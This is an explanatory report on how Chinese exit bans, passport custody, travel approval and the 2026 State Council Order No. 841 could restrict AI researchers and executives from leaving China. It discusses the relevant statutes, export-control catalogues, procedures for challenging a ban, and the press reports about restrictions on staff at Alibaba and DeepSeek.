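# Exit Controls and Passport Restrictions on Chinese AI Researchers and Executives

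## What exit bans, held passports and travel approval are

Chinese citizens no longer need an exit visa to go abroad, but the state can bar a specific person from leaving, and officials and employers have several milder ways to control who travels. For years these controls applied mostly to civil servants, managers of state firms, scientists in sensitive fields, debtors and dissidents. Since 2025 the press has reported that they also apply to people at private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

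The reports matter because they bear on whether Beijing could keep an AI lab's staff in the country if it wanted to take over the lab or contribute it to a joint international project. Engineers, unlike servers and offices, can get on a plane. Even if they all stayed, the state might not be able to make use of what they know.

### Five degrees of restriction

"Travel restrictions" can mean anything from advice against travel to a refusal at passport control. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

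| Degree | Who imposes it | What happens at the airport | Can the person ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Officials, often informally | At most a warning | Yes, at some cost in goodwill |
| Reporting a trip | An agency or employer | No known check | Yes, at the risk of trouble afterwards |
| Prior approval | An agency or employer | Depends on whether an authority has also given the name to border officers | Only if no authority has done so |
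| Passport custody | An employer or official body | Officers turn back anyone without a valid document | Not once the employer has the passport |
| Exit ban | A court, ministry or other competent authority | Officers refuse exit | No, short of crossing the border illegally |

Early on, AI staff seem to have encountered these controls as advice. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg article, cites a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese authorities had told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, without banning such trips outright. Someone who went anyway would have broken no published rule, though a founder who needs official goodwill may not feel very free to go. Order No. 841, a regulation on exit and entry by the State Council (China's cabinet) in force since 15 September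 2026, also provides for formal advice. Under Article 2, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), immigration officers warn people bound for dangerous countries and "when necessary" dissuade them. Article 2 concerns war, crime, disasters and epidemics, not technology, and it includes no power to stop a traveller who insists.

A duty to report trips leaves the decision with the traveller. Bloomberg's sources said some AI engineers at private firms had for some time been required to report foreign travel plans to the authorities, without necessarily needing permission. The duty is probably most useful to the state as early warning, since an agency that learns of a trip two weeks ahead has time to impose a stricter control.

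In May 2026, a Bloomberg article in ThePrint reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI startup founders, researchers and executives to get approval before leaving the country. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. In September, 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed a later Bloomberg report that some of these people's spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The requirement was not a blanket ban on leaving, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted person's family.

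The May article gives no case of someone who bought a ticket without asking for approval, so it is unclear whether the requirement is enforced at the border. The agency may already have entered the person's name in the border system and may lift the block for each trip it approves, which would make "approval" an exit ban with exceptions. Or it may only have given an instruction, in which case the person could fly and face the consequences later. Song and Guan (2026) make this legal distinction for public officials in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They treat failure to get an employer's approval as generally an internal administrative matter, and write that a restriction binds at the border only when a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. An employer's consent to a trip also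 does not protect the traveller from another authority's ban.

Holding a person's passport can stop them leaving without any decision by a ministry or court. Articles 11 and 12 of the National People's Congress' *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) require citizens to show a passport or other travel document at the border and bar them from leaving without a valid one. An employer that keeps an employee's passport can therefore produce much the same result as an exit ban. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that government employees increasingly have to hand in their passports for "safekeeping" and need official approval to get them back. The practice had long been common among senior officials and has spread to lower-level staff, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say the aim is to prevent corruption and leaks of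 state secrets. Firstpost, relaying the Financial Times, quoted a primary school teacher in Sichuan who had to apply to the city education bureau to travel abroad. Radio Free Asia's *Is China taking away people's passports?* describes teachers and staff of state-owned banks having to choose between surrendering their passports and asking permission.

Holding passports does not prevent all travel, however. Someone who never hands in a passport can still leave, because the border officer sees a valid document and has no order to refuse it. Travel to Hong Kong and Macao requires a separate permit, so an employer that holds only the passport cannot stop those trips. Employers also lack the state's power to take a passport by force. The legal scholar Song (2022), in *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China*, lists courts, prosecutors, police, national security organs and administrative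 supervisory authorities, but not employers, as the bodies that may seize the passports of parties to a pending case. Employers do have leverage through the job itself, and certain public servants and employees of state firms must also supply a statement from their employer when they apply for an ordinary passport.

An exit ban needs no cooperation from the traveller or the company. The deciding authority sends the name to the immigration authorities, officers enter it in the border control database, and it comes up at the traveller's next passport check. Under the Shandong High People's Court's 2019 notice to the province's courts, *关于调整限制出境相关工作的补充通知*, a court fills in a form with the person's identity card number, the deciding body and the body that approved the request. Each request runs for at most three months by default, six months for people with unsettled civil cases or unpaid tax,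 and a year for suspects in terrorism or major national security cases. These limits apply to each request, not to the total length of a ban, and Song notes that courts can extend a ban repeatedly.

Until recently, most people under a ban found out at the airport. A 1987 notice called for the authorities to tell them as early as possible, but Song found that officers typically just recorded their names. One scholar Song cites counted thousands of travellers at Shanghai's Pudong airport alone who learned of a ban just before boarding. Article 6 of Order No. 841 now requires the authority that decides on a ban to give written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and means of appeal. The authority may skip the notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. The national security exception could easily apply to a leading AI researcher, who may therefore still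 find out at the airport.

### Who makes the decisions

Six kinds of body recur in the law and in the reported cases:

- The National Immigration Administration runs passport control and carries out exit bans that other bodies have decided.
- The Ministry of Commerce administers controls on technology exports, and under Order No. 841 it can decide on an exit ban when a breach of those controls may endanger industrial or technological security.
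- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reviewed the purchase by the US company Meta of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore.
- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service.
- Courts can stop people with unsettled civil cases from leaving, and debtors who defy a judgment.
- Employers, whether private companies, state firms or universities, can hold passports and refuse leave but cannot give orders to a border officer.

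### Holding people and obtaining what they know

Much of what an AI lab owns is stored in files that are easy to copy, including its code, internal documents and model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). A government that controlled the servers could copy all these files without help from the people who created them.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use in their work but have not written down, and that passes mainly through working together. For example, during a large training run, the model's error may fall steadily for weeks and then start to climb. The engineers suspect the data, the hardware and the settings, and try several fixes until one works. The logs record the error curve and the final settings, but often not the reasons behind them, such as which causes the team ruled out or which fix seemed to work on a small model but failed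 on a large one. An outsider with the weights can run the finished model, but may have to repeat failures that any member of the old team would have known to avoid when training the next one.

Chinese policy seems to be aimed partly at this kind of knowledge. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reported that the consultancy Trivium took the State Council's Order No. 841 as a sign of how serious China is about preventing the transfer of "key tech and technical knowledge". Song and Guan advise technology companies to ask whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even oral communications could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. None of the measures in the table prevents someone who is barred from travelling from explaining a method over a video call.

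An exit ban directly helps keep a researcher away from a rival, at least one that wants the researcher on its own premises, but it does very little to secure the researcher's help beyond keeping them in the country. A researcher who may not leave China can still resign, work slowly, or keep quiet about a hunch that would have saved a month. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of the think tank Carnegie China, as saying of retaining talent that "carrots are more important than sticks". His point seems even stronger when the state needs researchers to teach others what they know.

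The two scenarios also call for different tools. In a takeover the lab remains in China, and an exit ban would at least keep its key staff there. A joint international project might have its laboratory abroad, and an exit ban would then hold back the people China meant to contribute. Beijing would have to let them leave and be fairly confident that they would return. Prior approval fits that better, because an agency can grant one trip and refuse the next. The reported extension to families might also help, since a researcher whose spouse and children need permission to travel has a strong reason to come home. That effect is an inference, however, and the purpose 黃 gives is to stop technology, expertise and sensitive information from flowing to the United States.

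### What kinds of evidence exist

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law allows State Council departments to stop a citizen from leaving China if that person "may endanger national security or interests". A ministry could apply that clause to an AI researcher. Published law is the firmest evidence of such powers, but it doesn't show whether any ministry has used this one against an AI researcher.

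Press reports describe what agencies have told particular groups of people to do, but they rest on sources whom nobody outside the newsroom can question. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the subject was sensitive, a plausible reason in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* carried a Reuters summary with the caution that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The articles by Nusca, The Standard and ThePrint all go back to one Bloomberg story, so their agreement does not corroborate it.

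The legal and journalistic evidence is also hard to reconcile. Under the technology clause of Order No. 841, as Song and Guan read it, a ban requires an actual violation, and nobody may lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which monitors online discussion, has also said, according to ABC News, that the new rules target illegal cross-border activity and not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel. Yet in May, two months before the State Council published the order, Bloomberg's sources described officials picking people for their importance rather than for any violation. If both accounts are right, the approval requirement must rest on some other legal power or on informal pressure, and which of these it is would greatly affect what happens at the airport.

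Named cases are better evidence of use, but there are few of them in AI. The best known concerns two co-founders of Manus, whom the authorities barred from leaving China while investigating the company's sale to Meta, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. Counts of exit restrictions cover many more people, but seldom AI researchers or executives. According to Song, Chinese courts placed exit restrictions on 34,000 defaulting debtors in the three years before March 2019. This shows that China can enforce such restrictions at scale, but not how often it has used them to keep engineers in the country. Workforce data are more relevant because they record where AI researchers live and work, but they don't distinguish researchers who stay in China because of a ban from those who stay for a good job.

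## What Chinese statutes say about exit bans

The main legal basis for exit bans is Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which lists six grounds. Most concern people in trouble with a court, the police or a foreign immigration service. The fifth matters most for AI researchers, because a ministry can use it against someone who has broken no law.

### Article 12, item by item

A citizen covered by any of the six items "shall be prohibited from exiting China", according to the English version of the *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012) carried by the state newspaper China Daily. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the law. A US congressional commission reproduces the full Chinese text under the title *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). Article 89 of that text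 counts a trip from the mainland to Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan as an exit, so a ban also blocks travel to Hong Kong, which passport custody can leave open.

Item 1 stops travellers who have no valid travel document or who refuse or evade inspection. Because a valid document is required, holding a person's passport can prevent them from leaving China.

Item 2 covers anyone who has not finished serving a criminal sentence, and anyone who is a suspect or defendant in a criminal case. It doesn't mention a specific decision to stop the person, which items 3 and 5 call for. If the police name an engineer as a suspect in a trade secrets case, that alone is a ground for keeping the engineer in China.

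Item 3 requires an unsettled civil case and a court's decision that the person may not leave. It is not limited to debts, so a company that sued a departing engineer for breaking a non-compete agreement could at least ask for a ban. The item gives no guidance on how readily a court should agree.

Item 4 bars people from leaving the country for a set period if they have received a criminal penalty for border offences or if another country has sent them back for illegal exit, residence or work. It would be poorly suited to retaining talent because it covers only people with such a record.

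Item 6 covers any other circumstances set out in "laws and administrative regulations". Administrative regulations are issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, so it can add grounds for exit bans without a vote in the legislature, but a ministry or a city acting alone cannot. Order No. 841 added four grounds, including one for breaches of technology export rules, according to *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (Chen, Duan and Xie, 2026), a Chinese-language commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

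### The national security item

Item 5 applies when a competent department of the State Council decides that a citizen may not leave because "the national security or interest may be compromised". It doesn't require an offence, a charge or any past conduct. If a researcher who knew how a Chinese lab trained its best model were considering a job in California, a ministry that thought the move might damage China's interests could bar the researcher from leaving before they had accepted the job or disclosed anything.

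The 1985 statute that the present law replaced set a higher threshold. It required the department to believe that the person's departure would harm national security or cause major loss to national interests. The present law requires only a possible danger and omits the word "major".

The source of the danger is also less clear than before. In the Chinese text, the citizen is the one who "may endanger" national security and interests, and the item doesn't mention what would happen after departure. Song and Guan paraphrase it as requiring that the person's *departure* may endanger them. Their reading is sensible, since a ban on leaving does little about a danger that exists whether or not the person leaves. It would also require a ministry to explain why this person's trip is a problem. Under the literal wording, a ministry might not have to connect the danger to a trip.

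The law does not define "security" or "interests". The Chinese text joins them with 和, which ordinarily means "and", while the China Daily version and Song and Guan both use "or". If a ministry must find a danger to both, a purely commercial loss is not enough, but if either will do, losing a good engineer to a foreign competitor could qualify, at least where the state treats the industry as a national interest.

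Item 5 has one real limit, which is that only "relevant" departments of the State Council may use it. A city government that wanted to keep a local AI founder in China would have to persuade one of them, and so would the founder's own company. But the item doesn't specify which departments are relevant. The Ministry of State Security is an obvious candidate, but the wording doesn't exclude the Ministry of Commerce or the NDRC, which are also State Council departments. The item also sets no maximum length for a ban.

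### Foreigners and former citizens

Article 28, the equivalent list for foreigners, covers people with unfinished sentences, suspects and defendants, people whom a court has barred because of an unsettled civil case, and employers who owe wages and whom a State Council department or provincial-level government has decided to stop. It has no national security item. Its fourth item, like item 6 for citizens, refers to other laws and regulations. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) repeated these grounds in June.

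The omission looks deliberate, because Articles 21 and 25 of the same law allow officials to refuse a visa or entry to a foreigner who may endanger national security. The drafters apparently chose not to include that ground in the list for exit bans. An American engineer at a Chinese lab is therefore harder to stop from leaving than a Chinese colleague, unless the authorities open a criminal case or find a ground in another statute. The Japanese export-control body CISTEC points to this possibility in its 2026 note on the State Council's exit and entry rules, warning that Article 28 could apply to foreigners who break export-control law.

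Many people in AI were born in China and have since taken another nationality. China doesn't recognise dual nationality, and Song and Guan explain that a citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes a foreign nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. Such a person should come under Article 28. In practice, officers may question someone who never cancelled their household registration in China or who still uses a Chinese passport, because they may find two identities on record.

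### Other laws that create exit bans

Six other statutes either add their own grounds for exit bans or give detail to the items in Article 12. Border orders are renewable, and the table's limits on them come from a 2019 notice by the Shandong High People's Court.

| Law | Who decides | Whom it covers | For how long | Is notice to the person due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Procedure Law, with Article 12(2) | Police, prosecutors or the court handling the case | Suspects, defendants and people still serving a sentence | While the case or sentence lasts. For suspects and defendants, orders of up to three months, or a year in terrorism and major security cases. For offenders under public surveillance, on parole or temporarily serving outside prison, orders can last as long as the sentence, and for those with suspended sentences as long as the probation | Article 12 requires none |
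| Civil Procedure Law, with Article 12(3) | A court | Parties to an unsettled case, and debtors who defy a judgment. For a debtor company, its legal representative and the managers responsible for payment | Until the case ends or the debtor pays. Orders of up to six months | Yes, by a decision that the debtor can challenge |
| Tax Collection Administration Law | The tax authority | People who owe tax, and the legal representatives of companies that do | Until they pay or give security. Orders of up to six months | The exit clause requires none |
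| Enterprise Bankruptcy Law | The bankruptcy court | The company's legal representative, and any finance staff and managers the court adds | Until the bankruptcy case ends | The court serves its opening order on the company |
| Supervision Law | A supervisory commission, with approval at provincial level or above | People under investigation for abuse of public office, and "related persons" | While the commission needs it. Orders of up to three months | The exit clause requires none |
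| Counter-Espionage Law (2023 revision) | The Ministry of State Security, or for spying suspects a provincial or higher state security body | Citizens whose departure may harm national security or cause major loss to national interests, and anyone suspected of spying | A "certain period" that the law does not fix | Only the immigration authorities must receive notice |

A company's legal representative is the person registered to act for it, who in a startup is often a founder. A founder can therefore be barred from leaving China because the company owes tax or hasn't paid a supplier. The bankruptcy rule also restricts travel within China, requiring the people it covers to get the court's permission before leaving their place of residence.

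The Counter-Espionage Law comes closest to item 5 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law. It also covers citizens who are not suspected of anything, but it concerns danger that may arise after they leave the country, and it keeps the old phrase "major loss". A ministry that wants to stop an AI researcher from leaving can therefore use either law, but the Exit and Entry Administration Law has less demanding conditions.

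The Supervision Law concerns public officials, but "related persons" can include someone at a private firm. Shandong's courts use a list of reasons at the border that has separate entries for people suspected of paying bribes and for others connected with a corruption case. The Law on Combating Cross-Border Corruption, in force since 6 November 2026, probably strengthens this basis for exit bans. It defines corruption to include bribery of foreign officials by Chinese companies and citizens. Under Article 12, supervisory bodies are to build warning and "blocking" mechanisms against suspects who might flee abroad, but the article doesn't specify whether blocking means an exit ban.

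Several of these laws are under revision, and article numbers in older commentary can be out of date. CGTN (2024) reported an amendment to the Supervision Law that December. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) schedules the criminal procedure, bankruptcy and tax collection laws for review this year. The bankruptcy revision had reached only its second draft in August, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026), and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list any of the three among the laws adopted or amended on 6 November. The plan also includes the Exit and Entry Administration Law, but on a lower-priority list of bills for officials to study and draft, so Article 12 may change, but probably not soon.

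### From the decision to the border

The forms attached to the Shandong notice show the steps of an exit ban. For example, a startup founder's company might be in an unsettled contract dispute before a court in the province.

The court decides, under Article 12(3), that the founder may not leave. It then fills in a notice for the border authorities with the founder's photograph, travel document numbers, role in the case, the legal basis, the start and end dates, and a contact at the court. Officials at both the court and the body that approves border requests must sign and stamp the notice. The order applies at every mainland port unless the notice specifies a smaller area.

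The court also attaches proof of the legal ground, such as its record of opening the case. If secrecy prevents this, it may give a reference number instead. If the court can't release even the decision imposing the ban, it explains why in a covering letter and states clearly what the officer should tell the traveller.

Article 51 of the NPC Standing Committee's law requires airlines and other carriers to report passenger details in advance, so officers may know the founder is coming. At passport control, the officer finds the order and refuses exit. The model wording in the Shandong form names the dispute, the legal provision and the court, states that the traveller may not leave for the time being, and gives a contact for questions. Under the form's sample instruction, the officer also alerts the body that submitted the request. If the founder boards anyway, Article 56 allows the authorities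 to hold a plane they suspect of carrying a barred passenger, or to order it back after it has left.

Arguing with the officer is unlikely to help, because the border post is carrying out a court's decision. If the traveller objects, the court has to give the border post background and agreed explanations. The court also takes the main responsibility if the refusal leads to a public outcry or a diplomatic protest.

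To extend the ban, the court submits a second form. It contains much the same details as the first, with new dates, but has no space for the number of earlier renewals or the reason the earlier period was too short. Renewal may therefore take little more effort than the original request. To lift the ban early, the court submits a third form. Article 65 of the national law requires the deciding body to revoke a ban promptly once the grounds for it no longer exist and to inform the border authorities, but it sets no deadline and does not assign anyone else to check.

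The notice dates from 2019 and binds only one province's courts, but it passes on changes that the National Immigration Administration made to the form, so practice elsewhere is probably similar. It includes 41 reason codes that officials can enter when the reason is too secret to describe in writing. Code 301 means a spy, 380 a person with an unsettled civil case, and 393 staff with access to state secrets. None of the 41 codes refers to technology or export controls. If a ministry used the same list for a researcher who held no state secrets and whom it suspected of nothing, it would probably have to enter 399, the code for anyone else whom a law or regulation bars from leaving.

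### Challenging a ban

The Exit and Entry Administration Law has no procedure for contesting an exit ban. Article 64 allows foreigners to seek administrative review, in which an agency rather than a court reconsiders a decision. The article covers extended questioning, detention for investigation, confinement to an area and deportation, but not exit bans. Citizens have no equivalent article. Anyone contesting a ban has to rely on general laws, and which law applies depends on who imposed the ban.

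Debtors have the clearest route to challenge a court-ordered exit ban. Under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2015, a debtor has ten days from receiving the decision to ask the next higher court to reconsider, and that court has fifteen days to answer. The ban stays in force meanwhile. The debtor also knows that paying or offering security would end the ban.

A criminal suspect has fewer ways to challenge an exit ban, because courts don't accept administrative lawsuits against steps police take under the Criminal Procedure Law. In practice, the suspect has to get the case dropped to leave the country.

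The Administrative Review Law provides the general route for challenging a ministry's decision under item 5. A revised version took effect in January 2024 and new implementing rules in July 2026, according to a tax authority statement reposted by Webull, a brokerage app. The same ministry conducts the first review. If it upholds its decision, the person can sue or ask the State Council for a ruling, which is final. A review can take two or three months and a first trial another six, so a three-month border order could expire and be renewed more than once before a judge ruled on it.

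A researcher who learns at the airport only that the ban rests on item 5 could argue that the officers have the wrong person, that the order has expired, or that the body behind it is not a State Council department. These objections are useful against a sloppy ban, but if the ban was properly completed, the researcher has to rebut the claim that they may endanger national interests. That is very hard without knowing what the ministry fears, such as a job offer, a conference talk or a relative abroad. Proving that they have done nothing wrong would not help, because item 5 doesn't require wrongdoing.

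Chinese administrative law puts the burden of proof on the agency, so a ministry sued over an exit ban would have to produce evidence that its decision was lawful. In theory, failing to do so should count against it. But a court will take the case only if the plaintiff names a defendant and gives some factual basis for the claim, so a traveller who doesn't know which ministry made the decision may not get that far. If the case goes ahead, the court can keep evidence involving state secrets out of open session.

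Order No. 841 requires written reasons, but this may not help people barred from leaving under item 5, because the order makes an exception for national security, which is the basis for item 5 bans.

### The dispute over vagueness

Vague grounds for exit bans worsen the lack of advance warning that Song described, because people who can't tell whether the law covers them have no reason to check before booking a flight.

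Specialists who advise companies disagree about how far these rules reach. CISTEC reads Article 4 of Order No. 841 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no one has broken export-control rules. Song and Guan read the article as requiring an actual violation. The order's wording better supports Song and Guan, because the clause on technology begins with a citizen who "violates" the rules. But Article 12(5) already grants the broader power CISTEC describes, and the order doesn't repeal it. A researcher who has followed every export rule can therefore still be banned from leaving under Article 12(5), though not under the new clause.

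Officials defend the rules as protecting travellers and dealing with real abuses. Yang (2026), in the China Daily article *New rules to cut overseas travel risks*, cites an official statement that the order responds to new challenges in cross-border travel as China opens further. In a question-and-answer text that Webull carries in machine translation, officials mentioned citizens tricked into going abroad, people who leave on false pretexts to work in gambling or telephone fraud, and others who illegally transfer technology once abroad. Article 3 of the 2012 law also commits the state to protecting citizens' lawful right to travel, and Article 85 provides for disciplining officials who abuse their powers.

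This is a fair defence of rules aimed at fraud and illegal technology transfer, because a citizen can avoid breaking them. It is weaker for item 5. A defender could reply that no legislature can list every future threat to national security, and that publishing a list of indispensable people would help foreign recruiters. Both points have some force, but neither rules out a maximum term or a review of the secret reasons by someone outside the ministry.

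The law doesn't require a ministry to publish its decisions under item 5, or even an annual count of them, so readers can't tell from the statute whether ministries use item 5 against AI staff routinely or never.

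## The 2026 regulation on technology and leaving China

State Council Order No. 841, which Premier Li Qiang signed on 22 July 2026 and which took effect on 15 September, lets the ministries that control technology exports bar Chinese citizens who break technology export rules from leaving the country. This power is narrower than the national security item in Article 12 of the 2012 law, because it requires a violation.

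Most of the order's 19 articles deal with other matters, including warnings about dangerous destinations, foreigners' visas and the registration of agents who help people get travel documents. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), does not mention technology and says only that the order "refines restrictive measures". The articles that matter for AI staff are 3, 4 and 6.

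### Questions about the trip

Article 3 requires people applying to leave or enter China to give true and lawful reasons. Officials checking those reasons may question travellers and demand documents and "electronic data", and travellers must cooperate. If a traveller lies or hands over false papers, the immigration authorities can refuse to issue a passport or refuse exit.

It is not entirely clear when the article applies. Chinese citizens apply for a passport but don't apply to leave each time they travel, so one could read the article as covering only passport applications. But it also allows immigration authorities to refuse exit, which suggests that officers can ask the same questions at the airport.

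The order doesn't define electronic data either. Song and Guan call this check one of the most substantive changes, and expect officials to compare passport use, travel histories and household registration across databases. The wording also seems broad enough to include messages on a phone. A researcher who says she is going on holiday when she has a job interview in San Francisco has made a false statement. An officer who finds the interview in her email could turn her back without involving any ministry.

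Article 3 also makes employers and hosts responsible for the truth of any invitation or supporting letter they write. According to Chen, Duan and Xie, the fines for false ones are 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for an individual and 10,000 to 50,000 yuan for an organisation, with separate fines for the managers responsible. These sums are trivial for an AI company, but they give its personnel department a reason to ask what a trip is for.

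### Three new grounds for an exit ban

Article 4 adds three grounds. (Chen, Duan and Xie count four because they include refusals for false statements under Article 3.)

Under the first, the immigration authorities can ban someone from leaving China if they have served administrative detention (a short period in custody without a trial) for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts six months to three years from the end of the penalty. It is unlikely to affect many AI researchers.

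The second ground covers citizens who broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests. Either a State Council department or the government of the person's home province can impose the ban, though the province must first have an embassy or similar body verify the facts. The ban also lasts six months to three years, but the period starts when the person returns to China. An engineer who passed on controlled technology while working overseas could therefore come home to visit family and be unable to leave. The rule may partly defeat its purpose, since engineers who know about it have a good reason not to return.

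The third ground, which concerns technology, applies when a Chinese citizen breaks export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, and the Ministry of Commerce or another relevant State Council department decides to stop them from leaving. Each of these conditions limits the power, some much more than others.

The ground covers only Chinese citizens. It appears to include Chinese engineers who work for foreign companies, according to a Kyodo News report cited by Hamamoto (2026) in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, a column on the website of a Japanese export-control software company. People from Taiwan are in an awkward position because Beijing regards them as Chinese citizens. *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters article in the Express Tribune, quotes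 Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, who was particularly worried about Taiwanese in the tech sector. Beijing dismissed the concern and said the rules give Taiwanese better legal protection. Foreigners may still face exit bans under other new rules. The Jerusalem Post reported in June that two decrees from April allow such bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China.

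Under this clause, the person must have broken export-control rules, technology import and export rules, or "other regulations". The last phrase is open-ended, and a ministry might use it to cover the rules on sending data abroad. The clause doesn't require a conviction or a fine. The first ground does require a completed penalty, so the drafters chose to leave that requirement out here. It seems that the ministry itself can determine that a violation occurred, in the same decision that imposes the ban.

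The violation must be one that "may endanger" industrial or technological security, terms the order does not define. According to a compliance commentary reprinted in a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce development centre (2026), this moves the threshold from actual harm to possible harm. A ministry could probably argue that almost any unlicensed export of a restricted technology meets this test, since the state restricts technologies because it thinks they are important. The engineer's best reply would be that the material was already public or out of date.

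The order requires both a violation and a danger to security, but several press summaries missed this. The Express Tribune described the rules as barring citizens "deemed a potential threat", without the violation, and Asia Times (2026) listed people who break the rules "or" may endanger security. In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a client note from the law firm DLA Piper, Zhou (2026) reads the order the same way as Song and Guan.

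**The decision must come from a State Council department.** The clause names the Ministry of Commerce but also allows other departments. The Ministry of Science and Technology is an obvious candidate because it issues the list of restricted technologies jointly with the Ministry of Commerce. Provincial governments can use the second ground but not this one. Hamamoto points out that the clause looks like an immigration rule but works as a way to enforce export controls.

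The third ground has no time limit, unlike the other two. The commentary in the Shenzhen bulletin takes this to mean that a ban can be indefinite and calls it the harshest restriction in the order. The 2012 law requires the authority to lift a ban once its grounds no longer exist, but a past violation can't be undone, so the engineer would have to show that the danger has passed. That might not take long in AI, where a training method can be obsolete in a year or two, but the ministry would decide whether the danger had passed.

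### Written reasons and when officials can withhold them

The Shenzhen commentary notes that no earlier administrative regulation had spelled out remedies in export-control cases, so the written notice that Article 6 requires is an improvement on learning of a restriction from a border officer.

But the notice may arrive after the restriction takes effect. Song and Guan write that the person must receive it beforehand, but Sinocism's text of the article contains no such requirement. It requires the authority to notify the immigration service promptly and the person in writing, but sets no deadline for the written notice. A ban could therefore be active in the border database for weeks before the person is notified.

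The exception for national security and criminal investigations also covers "similar matters", which is a problem when a ministry uses the technology ground. The ministry has already decided that the person may endanger industrial or technological security, so it can easily say that an explanation could affect national security. The draft Export Control Law that CISTEC translated in January 2020 had already made a similar connection, tying export control as a whole to China's "overall" concept of national security, which goes well beyond military matters.

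If the deciding authority withholds its reasons, the officer at passport control can't give them to the traveller, because Article 6 has officers pass on only what the authority put in its notice to them.

### How a person can export AI technology

The third ground depends on a violation of export rules, which an individual could break without shipping anything. The State Council's Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration define an export as moving technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This includes licensing patents, transferring technical secrets, providing technical services, and "other" ways of transferring technology.

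If an engineer in Hangzhou charges a foreign company to explain over a video call how to clean speech data for training, the engineer has exported a technical service. A full-time job abroad is harder to classify, because ordinary employment isn't obviously trade, investment or cooperation. But an engineer who teaches a new employer a former employer's unpublished methods has passed on a technical secret, and "other" ways of transferring technology might well include that.

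Article 5 of the regulations permits free import and export of technology unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The exceptions are in a catalogue that the two ministries maintain. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has translated it, the catalogue contains a list of technologies that may not leave China under any circumstances and a much longer list of restricted ones. An exporter needs preliminary approval before starting substantive negotiations with the foreign side over a restricted technology, and a licence before exporting it.

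The catalogue is specific and rather miscellaneous. The 2020 revision dropped caffeine synthesis from the prohibited part and narrowed an entry on silkworms. It also added the main AI entries to the restricted part, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok. These include:

- personalised recommendation based on data analysis, the kind of technology that chooses videos for TikTok's users
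- "interactive interface" technology, which includes speech recognition, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding"
- speech synthesis.

The July 2025 revision did not change them. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reported that the revision added one item on battery cathodes, removed three items, and changed one on metallurgy.

None of these AI entries names large language models, their weights or the methods for training them. A ministry could try to stretch "interactive understanding" to cover a chatbot. It would have more trouble covering an engineer who knows how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, which is the sort of tacit knowledge a rival lab would most want. There is no obvious rule under which the technology ground would apply to such people.

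But the ministries could fill the gap quickly. They made the 2025 changes through a joint notice, Announcement No. 28 of 2025, which took effect the day they published it. They could add an entry on training large models the same way, and anyone who then advised a foreign lab on the subject without a licence would be in violation.

Separate export-control rules cover technologies with both civilian and military uses, and these rules may reach further into personal dealings. The 2020 draft of the Export Control Law counted a Chinese citizen providing a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation as an export, as well as moving the item out of China. The final law kept that idea, so a Chinese engineer could violate the rules even if the technology did not cross the border at the time.

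The US and Japan have similar rules on handing over technology. Hamamoto explains that under the US rule, showing controlled source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and even an oral briefing counts. But neither country has a matching rule that stops the expert from leaving.

#### Sending staff abroad under Order No. 837

Order No. 837, the State Council's regulation on outbound investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13, as quoted by Chen, Duan and Xie, forbids investors to transfer export-prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving cross-border technical guidance or arranging training. The ban also covers related goods, services and data. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) writes that earlier rules on outbound investment were not linked to export controls in this way.

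The passage that Chen, Duan and Xie quote concerns *prohibited* technologies, while the AI entries above are only *restricted*. But Zhong Lun, another Chinese law firm, summarises the order as tightening control over both, so a company that sent engineers to rebuild its speech recogniser in Singapore without a licence would be taking a considerable risk. Zhong Lun says an investor who breaks the order can lose the right to invest abroad for up to three years.

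Article 13 applies to investors, so it doesn't cover an engineer who simply takes a job. But Reed Smith notes that the order's definition of an investor now includes individuals living in China, and that its definition of investment includes acquiring control or management rights. Article 13 could therefore apply personally to a founder who sets up a company in Singapore and moves the team there.

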